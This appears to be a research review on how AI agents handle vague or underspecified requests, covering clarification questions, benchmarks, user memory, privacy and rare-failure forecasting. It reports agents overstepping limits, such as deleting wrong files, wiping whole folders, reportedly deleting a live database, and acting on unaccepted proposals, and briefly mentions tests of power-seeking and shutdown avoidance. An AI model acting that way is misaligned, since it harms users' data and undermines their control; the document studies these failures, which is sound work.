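Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, applied this kind of reasoning to instructions with several steps. They trained one neural network, the listener, to turn directions into movements, and another, the speaker, to describe movements in words. Given some directions, the listener proposed up to 40 routes. The system then scored each route by how likely the speaker was to describe it in those words, and combined this with the listener's score. The method doesn't strictly follow Bayes' rule, because it uses the listener's score in place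 of the prior, and that score already depends on the words.

In one example, the directions are to walk along a blue carpet and pass two objects. Both a long route and a short one fit these directions. The ordinary listener takes the long route, which ends at a sofa. The combined system stops earlier, because a speaker who meant the long route would more likely have said "go to the sofa".

On a set of navigation tasks, this raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, with the largest gains on directions several sentences long. On three other sets, with tasks such as mixing coloured liquids, the gains were 2.3, 1.8 and 0 points. The combined system also beat a group of ordinary listeners with the same total number of networks, so the improvement did not come only from using more networks. But the method always picks a route, even when two are almost equally likely.

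### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that thinks last year's logs are the likelier reading, at 0.7, still has to decide whether to delete them. Suppose that deleting the wrong logs costs 100, in whatever units the user cares about, and that a question costs 2 in time and attention. Acting on the likelier reading has an expected cost of

0.3 × 100 = 30

Asking carries a penalty of 2 if the answer settles the matter, so the agent should ask. With these penalties, it should act without asking only if it is more than 98% sure. Even if one answer in ten were wrong, the expected penalty for asking would be 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12, still less than 30.

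The decision reverses if mistakes become cheaper, the agent becomes surer or questions become more expensive:

| Situation | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 2 | Ask |
| Restoring the wrong files costs only 5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 2 | Guess |
| The agent is 99% sure | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 2 | Guess |
| The agent would have to wake someone up | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 40 | Guess |

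Stopping is sometimes better than guessing or asking. In the last row, if leaving all the logs in place until morning costs 10, the agent should wait. But if the disk will fill up overnight and halt the company's website, waiting could cost far more than 30.

Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer its value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. In the first row of the table, the answer reduces the expected cost from 30 to 0, so it is worth 30, or 28 after subtracting the cost of the question. An answer that would not change what the agent does is worth nothing, even if the agent learns a lot from it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) sets up each task as an optimisation problem so that a solver can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

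Dong and colleagues had language models make this calculation. The model estimates the probability of each possible intent, simulates the answers to a question, and asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. One test mixed guessing an animal, where success was worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with this method and 3.65 with the best of the simpler rules, such as always asking five questions.

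The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best simple rule, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method should not do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also assumed the size of the penalty rather than measuring it with real users.

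Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, added the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. If a correction takes little effort, acting can be a good way to find out what the user wants. When they allowed corrections in a test of ambiguous questions, their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method they compared needed more. The users in this test were language models, so it didn't measure how annoyed people would be at having to correct mistakes. The approach also works only if the mistake can be corrected, and a deleted log may not be recoverable.

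### How often agents guess

Earlier tests suggest that agents ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that in one test, all ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, especially late in long conversations. In another, agents tended to invent missing details when they called a software tool. More reasoning does not seem to help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer.

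Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied what such guesses do to computer systems. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of system-administration tasks, such as deleting an expired file or rolling back a software release. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in three ways:

- how clearly the instruction states the intended action (four levels)
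- how precisely it identifies the target, from a unique name to something like "the old one" (four levels)
- how much damage a mistake could do, from a contained development system to a shared one that customers rely on (two levels)

The system and the correct action stay the same in all 32 versions. A program compares the system before and after each run. If the task is to delete one expired file, safe success means the agent deletes that file and changes nothing else. Deleting a different file counts as a wrong target. Wiping the whole folder counts as excessive scope, even though the expired file was in it. A single run can involve both errors.

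The researchers tested three models in three coding agents, which are programs that let a model run commands. They turned off the step in which a person approves each command. The next table gives percentages of all runs.

| Agent and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Either error | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
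| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

Every agent made errors more often than it succeeded safely. The paper's headline rate of agents overstepping a boundary, 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, is higher than the figures here because it covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

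DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most errors, because it hardly ever stopped. Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, it had about 15 more safe successes and about 19 more runs with errors per hundred. The extra successes would outweigh the extra errors only if an error did less harm than a success did good, which is unlikely when the error is deleting someone else's data. The comparison also understates Haiku's performance, since many of its questions would have led to a success if answered.

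Vague targets reduced safe success the most. When the instruction named a unique target, agents succeeded safely in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest targets, they succeeded safely in only 8.6% of such runs and acted on the wrong target in 75.1%. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, lowering the safe success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). An agent that weighed the possible damage, as in the logs example, would have been much more cautious when a mistake could spread. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the wording of the instruction changed, and an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way. Still, Ji and colleagues found that the possible damage made almost no difference in any of the five combinations.

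Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but a vaguer intent did not consistently lead to more questions. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three servers the user means, whereas a vague intent gives it nothing specific to ask about.

The rates don't measure how often agents make such errors at work, because Ji and colleagues deliberately made most of the instructions vague, and many companies require a person to approve risky commands. Two of the three models were also small, and stronger models might do better.

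### What is missing, and what software surrounds the model

AM-Bench tests newer models and distinguishes between kinds of missing information. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or repairing a faulty program. Each task has a full request and six weaker versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal only names the file.

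They ran five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its tool calls. Running everything three times brought the total to 20,160 runs. The table shows averages across all models and harnesses.

| Request | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Both | Both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
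| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal or context was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as they did with clear ones but broke the rules, and measuring only completion would not reveal this.

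The zero for missing constraints needs some care because the researchers scored agents against rules the agents had never been told. In the scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open certain protected files. The version with missing constraints drops this rule and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful, so an agent that opens the protected files has followed its instructions. The result shows that agents don't follow rules they haven't been told and rarely ask whether such rules exist.

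Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask scored as a failure. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same model, harness and task under the full request. This assumes that the user's answer supplies everything missing. If so, answers would nearly triple the success rate when the goal is missing but hardly help when constraints are missing, because agents seldom ask about constraints.

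Success with full requests poorly predicted success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with full requests but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the other six conditions. The effect of the harness depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek's larger model by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

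Results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict on what determines whether an agent asks. In AM-Bench, the rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, whereas Ji and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on the model. Much of the variation between harnesses comes from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. In UnderSpecBench, the surrounding software also mattered for one model, Codex-5.1-mini, which asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. If so, developers may be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining its model.

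### Training models to ask useful questions

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions when necessary does not work well. Li, Wu and Meng found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask better questions on an agent's behalf. Information gain is the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. Their model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reads the conversation after each of the agent's tool calls and either asks the user a question or stays silent. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, written out as a sentence, and measure how probable the model finds each token of it:

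reward = average ln *P*(goal token) after the answer − average ln *P*(goal token) before the question

If a simulated user's answer to the model's question raises the probability of every token from 0.2 to 0.3, the reward is ln 0.3 − ln 0.2, or about 0.41. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting exchange can earn a negative reward. The simulated user reveals details only when a question is specific, so the model cannot earn much by asking the user to say more.

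Deng and colleagues trained the model on conversations between simulated shop customers and an agent, then tested it with five agents on other shop tasks and on airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, while the average number of steps per task rose only from 24.6 to 24.9. The questions added 1.2 steps but saved the agents some other steps. An untrained model more than four times as large asked twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate.

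The gain is small but probably real, since all five agents improved. Most of it came from the 50 airline tasks, where the average gain of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three extra tasks per agent. The agents also failed mostly for reasons other than missing information. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks when requests were vague, 17.8% when the trained model asked questions, and 18.0% when the agent received the user's full intent at the start.

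Information gain also doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. Learning the colour of a shirt could score as highly as learning which order to cancel. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of their method that used information gain instead of the value of information, and it was about as accurate but asked more questions. The value of information is harder to train on, though, because someone has to put a number on how bad each possible mistake would be.

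### Whether agents should ask more

People delegate work to save time and attention, and an agent that keeps asking questions uses up much of what they would have saved. How disruptive a question is also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research on human–computer interaction which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one.

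People may also stop paying attention to questions. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those actions may have been fine, but someone who routinely clicks "yes" is likely to approve a bad one eventually. A question that offers a choice, such as "last year's logs or the retired server's?", is harder to answer without thinking.

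Asking more questions does not always improve the work. With Deng and colleagues' method, success levelled off or fell when many questions were allowed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model that learned to ask programmers only relevant questions that they could answer. The model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

A silent guess can also cause harm that users may discover only when it is too late to intervene. Ji and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent working on a task for a test system reportedly deleted a company's live database.

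These costs can be compared over a day's work. Suppose an agent receives 40 requests. Two are like the request about the logs, with an expected cost of 30 each if the agent guesses. The other 38 are nearly clear, with a 1% chance of a mistake that would cost 10, so guessing costs 0.1 each. If a question costs 2, then

never asking costs 2 × 30 + 38 × 0.1 = 63.8

always asking costs 40 × 2 = 80

asking only about the two risky requests costs 2 × 2 + 38 × 0.1 = 7.8

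The objection to constant questions is right here, because an agent that always asks does worse than one that never asks. But under the best policy the agent still asks two questions, and it can identify them only if it considers how much damage a mistake would do. UnderSpecBench suggests that current agents hardly do this.

A separate check can catch some of the guesses that an agent fails to question. A guardrail program built by She and colleagues examines each tool call before the agent carries it out. It uses a language model to check whether the choice of tool, the details and the interpretation can all be traced to the request or its context. If they can't, it blocks the call, and the agent can ask the user. On one benchmark, the guardrail missed 2.1% of the runs in which the agent had departed from the user's intent, compared with 44.3% for a model that only judged whether each action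 was acceptable. On another, it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4% for that model, and interrupted 13.0% of successful runs, compared with 31.2%. A better check can therefore reduce both bad guesses and needless interruptions, although stopping about one successful run in eight would still annoy many users.

Often the agent can also make a wrong guess less harmful. It could move last year's logs to an archive for a month and tell the administrator what it has done. The harm from a wrong guess would then be 5 instead of 100, and acting at once would be better than asking. The agent may be unable to take back a payment or an email to a customer, so asking is most likely to be worth the interruption for those requests.

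## Requests whose meaning depends on the user

An agent doesn't need to ask a clarifying question if it knows the user well enough to answer it. For example, "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" doesn't name a restaurant, but someone who had kept the user's diary for a year could probably name it. The same request from another user would refer to a different restaurant.

A dataset that pairs each instruction with one correct response cannot represent this, however large it is. Suppose that 60% of people who ask for "a seat on the morning flight" want an aisle seat and 40% want a window. An agent that receives only the sentence can do no better than book the aisle every time, so

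best possible accuracy = largest share of users who want the same response = 60%

A million more examples would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't raise it. The limit is far lower for the restaurant request, because hardly any two users have the same usual restaurant. To do better, the agent needs facts about the user as well as the instruction.

### What an agent may need to know

These facts differ in where an agent can find them and in how they mislead it.

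| Kind of fact | Example | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private name | "The Tuesday treatment" for a way of editing photographs | Earlier conversations | The user starts to mean something else by it |
| Habit | Cycling before work | A log of past activity | The user takes up something else |
| Stable preference | Aisle seats | Past choices, or the user's own statement | It doesn't hold on every trip |
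| Standing instruction | "When I book concert tickets, look for a hotel too" | The user's own statement | The agent applies it too widely |
| Fact of the occasion | Three people are coming tomorrow | Usually only the user | The agent guesses it from past occasions |

Knowing a user's preference doesn't give an agent permission to act on it. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a user's dislike of sales pitches doesn't authorise an assistant to reject them.

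### Instructions the user states once

The simplest way to tell an agent these things is to write them down. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduces NLSI, a dataset for testing whether models can apply such written instructions. Each example contains a conversation, a profile of about ten standing instructions, and the correct commands for a search or booking service. If the user asks for a good film, and the profile mentions fantasy films and cinemas in Santa Rosa, the model should search for fantasy films in Santa Rosa.

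The model has to select the instructions that apply, about two of the ten on average, and turn them into commands. Matching words is a poor way to select them, because one instruction can make another relevant. A user who asks for a flight might have an instruction to prefer American Airlines and another to choose economy when flying American Airlines, which applies only because of the first. A keyword search selected exactly the right set in 17.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 68.5% when it checked a second time for instructions it had missed.

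GPT-4 still produced fully correct commands in only 46.0% of cases. This rose to 58.5% when the researchers gave it the right instructions, so poor selection explains only some of the failures. The hardest cases involved instructions that link two services, such as searching for a hotel whenever the user asks about places to visit. GPT-4 got at most 16.1% of these right, or 30.9% when given the right instructions. Current models would probably do better, but real profiles are also messier. Most of the irrelevant instructions in NLSI concerned unrelated subjects, whereas a real user might have three old instructions about restaurants.

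### Searching a record of past activity

Apps record many of their users' habits, which few people would think to write down in full. An agent can store this record and search it when a request arrives. Typically, a program converts the request and each past event into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then adds the events whose lists are closest to the request's list to the model's prompt.

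An agent that searches for similar past events can retrieve irrelevant ones. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant retrieves their taste for music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that true but irrelevant memories also affected the details agents entered when they called software tools, so this kind of mistake can change an agent's actions as well as its recommendations.

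A developer can avoid the search by giving the model the whole record, but the model may not use it. *Leto* (2026) reports a test in which the agent always had the full conversation history, including a preference the user had stated earlier, but followed that preference in only 3.3% of cases. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested memory systems on how users like to be assisted, and found that those based on retrieval did no better than having no memory. Some had stored the right preference but did not retrieve it when it mattered. Even with the right preference in memory, the model's default way of interacting was hard to override.

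### Household agents

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) uses a test called MEMENTO to measure how well an agent uses memories, separately from how well it finds them. A simulated robot first follows explicit instructions that also reveal something about the user, such as which cup is their favourite. Later it gets the same task in the same rooms, but the instruction identifies the cup only as "my favourite cup". The researchers always included the relevant memories among the five the robot received, and they gave it perfect perception and movement. The table shows success rates for three of the language models that planned the robot's actions.

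| Model | Explicit instruction | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

Tasks that need two memories also combine two goals, so some of the last drop is due to the tasks being longer. If success on each half were independent, GPT-4o would complete both about 72% of the time (0.851<sup>2</sup>) and Llama about 44%. Both models scored below these rates, Llama far below, which suggests that using two memories together adds difficulty beyond the extra length.

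The robots identified personal objects fairly well but had more trouble with routines. In one case, the user usually had the toys on a bench at "playtime", but the robot put them on the table in the TV room, where common sense might suggest they belong. Adding more memories to the prompt made performance worse.

In *PersONAL*, Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues (2025) gave agents requests such as "find Lily's backpack" in more than 30 simulated homes, along with a written description of who owned what. Human participants who steered through the same homes found the right object 63.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the best agent. When several owners could share an object, the agent's success rate fell to 20.0% and the human participants' to 60.1%.

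This gap is weaker evidence about personalisation than MEMENTO's, because PersONAL had no matching test with impersonal requests. Ziliotto and colleagues suspect the object detector, which often could not handle long descriptions. An agent might therefore know which backpack is Lily's but fail to recognise it. Both studies date from 2025, and neither tests current models. PersONAL also leaves out changes of ownership, such as Lily giving her backpack to her brother.

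### Profiles that the system writes

An agent can also keep a short profile of the user and include it in every prompt. In MEMENTO, a separate record of the user's objects and routines raised success for all the models. *Leto* reports that its profile put the relevant preference in the prompt 84% of the time, compared with 12 to 69% for other memory systems. The agent then followed the preference in 64% of those cases, so both steps worked about 54% of the time (0.84 × 0.64).

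The profile can contain things the user never agreed to. Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches, and the user changes the subject. If the system stores the offer as a preference, the assistant may start declining pitches weeks later. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user accepted the offer. An agent passed a pair if it acted when the user had accepted the offer and asked for confirmation when the user had ignored it. The best combination of model and memory system passed 23% of pairs. Agents often did worse when given more of the assistant's old proposals. With one memory system, the share of ignored proposals that Qwen3.8-Flash carried out rose from 26% to 53%.

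The models in this test were small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might do better. But the error begins when the system writes a note without recording who said what, and a stronger model that reads the note later could not recover the missing information.

### Learning from many users' preferences

Developers can also train a model on many people's judgements of responses. The model represents each person by a compact description, often a list of numbers, and learns to predict which response that person would prefer. For a new user, it estimates the description from a few of their choices between responses.

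For example, the description might record how much someone cares about price and quiet when choosing a hotel. Hotel A scores 9 for price and 3 for quiet, and hotel B scores 4 and 8. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are

hotel A: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8

hotel B: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8

If the weights are reversed, hotel A scores 4.2 and hotel B scores 7.2, so the same request leads to a different booking. The method can work in a city the user has never visited, where a list of past hotels would be little help.

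Generalisation works less well for users who care about things that few other people do, and it cannot supply private names or tomorrow's plans. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that people seldom state their preferences, so systems often have to infer them from behaviour. Moghe and colleagues add that learning preferences can require a lot of training data, and that users usually can't read or edit what was learned.

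### Booking the usual restaurant

Each of these methods can give an agent information about the user's past, but some details missing from a request cannot be found there. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents can distinguish these details from those that can. Their benchmark has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 imitation apps. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and the agent receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as bookings, payments and messages.

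Every missing detail is either inferable from the log or ask-only, meaning the agent can get it only by asking a simulated user. When Jordan says "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the request leaves out the restaurant's name, the time and the number of guests. The reservation log shows which restaurant Jordan means, so the agent should not ask about it. The time and number of guests depend on tomorrow's plans, so the agent should ask for both before making the booking. If the restaurant is full, the agent should tell Jordan and ask whether another would do.

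Suppose Jordan wants a table for four at 7:30, and the agent books the right restaurant, but for two people at 7:00. It made a reservation, so it gets full marks for action completion. It got only one of the three personal details right, so it scores a third for personalisation, and the task counts as a failure.

The benchmark also scores the agent's questions:

recall = ask-only details the agent asked about / all ask-only details

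precision = ask-only details the agent asked about / all details it requested

An agent that asked "Which restaurant, and what time?" would score 50% on both, because it asked about only one of the two ask-only details and one of its two questions was unnecessary. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Agent | Full success | Action completion | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Recall | Precision |
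|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

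Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions but fully succeeded in only 47.7% of tasks. Its recall was the highest of the seven agents, but still only about 44%. When the agents asked questions, they worded them clearly, so the main problem was failing to notice that they needed to ask.

Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of the details that it could learn only by asking the user, yet it got 39.3% of them right. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap suggests that many of its correct answers were guesses.

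Ning and colleagues found that more than four-fifths of two agents' failures involved at least one mistake about a personal detail. Sometimes an agent overlooked a detail that the request left unspecified, as when one booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in. In other cases an agent identified the missing detail but guessed it, as when one assumed that a ride "with friends" meant at most four people when there were five.

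Agents did considerably better when they began by listing what they couldn't settle from the log and asking about it. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0% and its full success from 39.2% to 53.8%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Per 100 tasks, it asked about 113 more questions and completed about 15 more tasks, or roughly eight extra questions for each extra success. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be compared with the burden of answering the questions.

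More history doesn't solve this problem. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and the full log added nothing further. But as the agent received more history, its recall on ask-only details fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. *The Severance Problem* (2026) similarly found that assistants with memory identified fewer of the missing facts about a person than assistants without it. Having a lot of information about someone may make a model less likely to detect what is missing.

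The benchmark is harsher on guessing than ordinary life is, because reviewers chose ask-only answers that differed from the app's defaults where possible, so that guesses would fail. If Jordan nearly always dines with one friend, a real assistant might reasonably book for two and mention it. The benchmark is also too easy in one respect, because reviewers edited the log wherever it gave mixed evidence about a preference. It has only one user, who is simulated.

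### When the record points the wrong way

An agent that gives every past event equal weight may be slow to adjust when a user's habits change. In one iPrefBench task, a user named Jordan asks the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout". He used to run, but for the past month he has cycled. The agent found his many old runs and started recording a run.

One remedy is to give recent events more weight. Suppose a user took 18 flights in window seats and then six in aisle seats. A simple count favours the window by 18 to 6. If each flight counts for 80% as much as the one after it, the aisle seats total about 3.7 and the window seats about 1.3, so the agent would choose the aisle. But the user may have sat on the aisle those six times only because they were travelling with a small child, and the agent can't tell that from the weights.

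A current request should override a habit when the two conflict, but the habit can still cause an agent to make mistakes. Someone who always takes the cheapest ride, for example, may want a premium car for an anniversary. Agents in iPrefBench got fewer personal details right on tasks of this kind than they did overall, although there were only 11 such tasks. In NLSI's conflict cases, GPT-4 was right at most 35.0% of the time when given the whole profile, compared with 70.2% when given only the relevant instructions.

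Other errors come from reading too much into a single event. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user who once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. While planning a child's birthday party, the user says the budget is not a concern, but an assistant could still treat them as careful with money because of the skipped trip. The same benchmark includes a user with severe social anxiety who needs private one-to-one appointments and would prefer a female practitioner "if possible". An assistant that treats the practitioner's gender as the main requirement could delay an urgent dermatology appointment.

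### Privacy

To fill in missing details well, an agent needs a detailed record of the user's life. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

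Accurate information about the user can also do harm when an agent shares it in the wrong context. An agent booking a work dinner might tell the restaurant about the illness behind the user's diet in a message copied to the user's colleagues. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether assistants hold back information that is sensitive, out of date or unsuited to the setting, or that the user has asked them to remove.

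### Who should write the profile

Moghe and colleagues argue for standing instructions in ordinary language because users can read and change them. If an agent books the wrong kind of seat, it can show the user which instruction it applied, and the user can correct it. Users cannot read or edit a preference stored in a model's weights in this way.

But users who have to write everything themselves will leave out most of what an agent needs. Jordan would probably never write down that he likes to sit at the bar in certain kinds of restaurant, although his bookings show it. Learned profiles are better at finding such habits, but they also make the wrong inferences described above.

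ChatGPT's saved memories fall between the two. Users can review and delete them, but Dash and colleagues found that the system had created 96% without an explicit request. They detected requests by looking for words such as "remember", so they may have missed some. Most entries (84%) were directly grounded in what users had said, but users can correct an entry only if they know it exists. Willison (2025) reported in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* that ChatGPT has also been able to draw on all of a user's past chats since April 2025. An edited list of memories therefore no longer shows everything that might influence a response.

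As a reasonable compromise, the agent could propose entries for the user to approve. The user can answer a question like "You've cycled every morning this month. Should I treat that as your usual workout?" in a few seconds, which prevents the same mistake every morning. The system would also have to store the answer, including any limits the user sets. When Chen and colleagues added a note of whether the user had accepted each proposal, the share of pairs that Qwen3.8-Flash passed rose from 9% to 34%. The model still failed about two-thirds, so for actions that are hard to reverse, a program that checks for the user's approval would be safer than relying on the model to do so.

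## What tests can show about an agent's grasp of intent

An agent that passes every prompt in a test may still fail some requests, because a few hundred prompts can easily include none that trigger a rare failure. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how common such failures could be.

### How much a perfect score rules out

If an agent fails each request with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it passes *n* requests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The limit is the failure rate at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

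(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an agent passes every test in a set, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an agent that passed all 541 prompts in IFEval, the limit would be 3/541, or 0.55%, which is about 5,500 failures in a million requests. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

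The prompts also have to be independent. IFEval++ has ten cousin prompts for each of the 541 cases, but failures cluster in certain cases, so a perfect score doesn't lower the limit to 3/5,410. If an agent always passed or failed all ten cousins together, the extra nine would add no information, and the limit would stay at 0.55%.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a check catches only a share *c* of failures, the limit rises to 3/(*c* × *n*). LIFT-Bench's judge caught 42% of failures when given only the relevant section. With that catch rate, a perfect score on 541 prompts would limit the failure rate only to 1.3%.

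Even then, the limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose 90% of users' requests resemble the test requests and 10% are of kinds the test left out. A perfect score limits the failure rate on the first group to 0.55% but sets no limit for the second, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.5%. The Good-Turing estimate can suggest how often requests will be new, but not how well the agent will handle them.

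### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can learn more from the same requests by running each one many times. If an agent mishandles a request once in 1,000 runs, a single run will probably miss the problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. It then used the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

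They found that the highest risk grows in a regular way. If *Q* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *Q* by roughly the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75, and the last two rows are forecasts:

| Requests | −log<sub>10</sub> *Q* | Failure rate of the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
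| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down.

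A factor of ten is a wide margin, but even a rough forecast of a failure that has not yet happened can help a developer decide whether to release an agent. The forecast assumes that later requests come from the same source as the sample and that the pattern continues beyond it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may use models in new settings as the models' abilities grow. They also fitted the pattern to only the ten riskiest requests and checked it on sets at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, whereas popular models receive billions of requests.

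The second assumption may be doubtful for misunderstandings. An agent might handle nearly every request perfectly but misread one unusual phrase every time, and a small sample would contain no sign of the problem. The researchers could often recognise dangerous information by a keyword, but a misunderstanding, such as archiving the wrong logs, is harder to detect because no keyword reveals it.

### How simulated users differ from people

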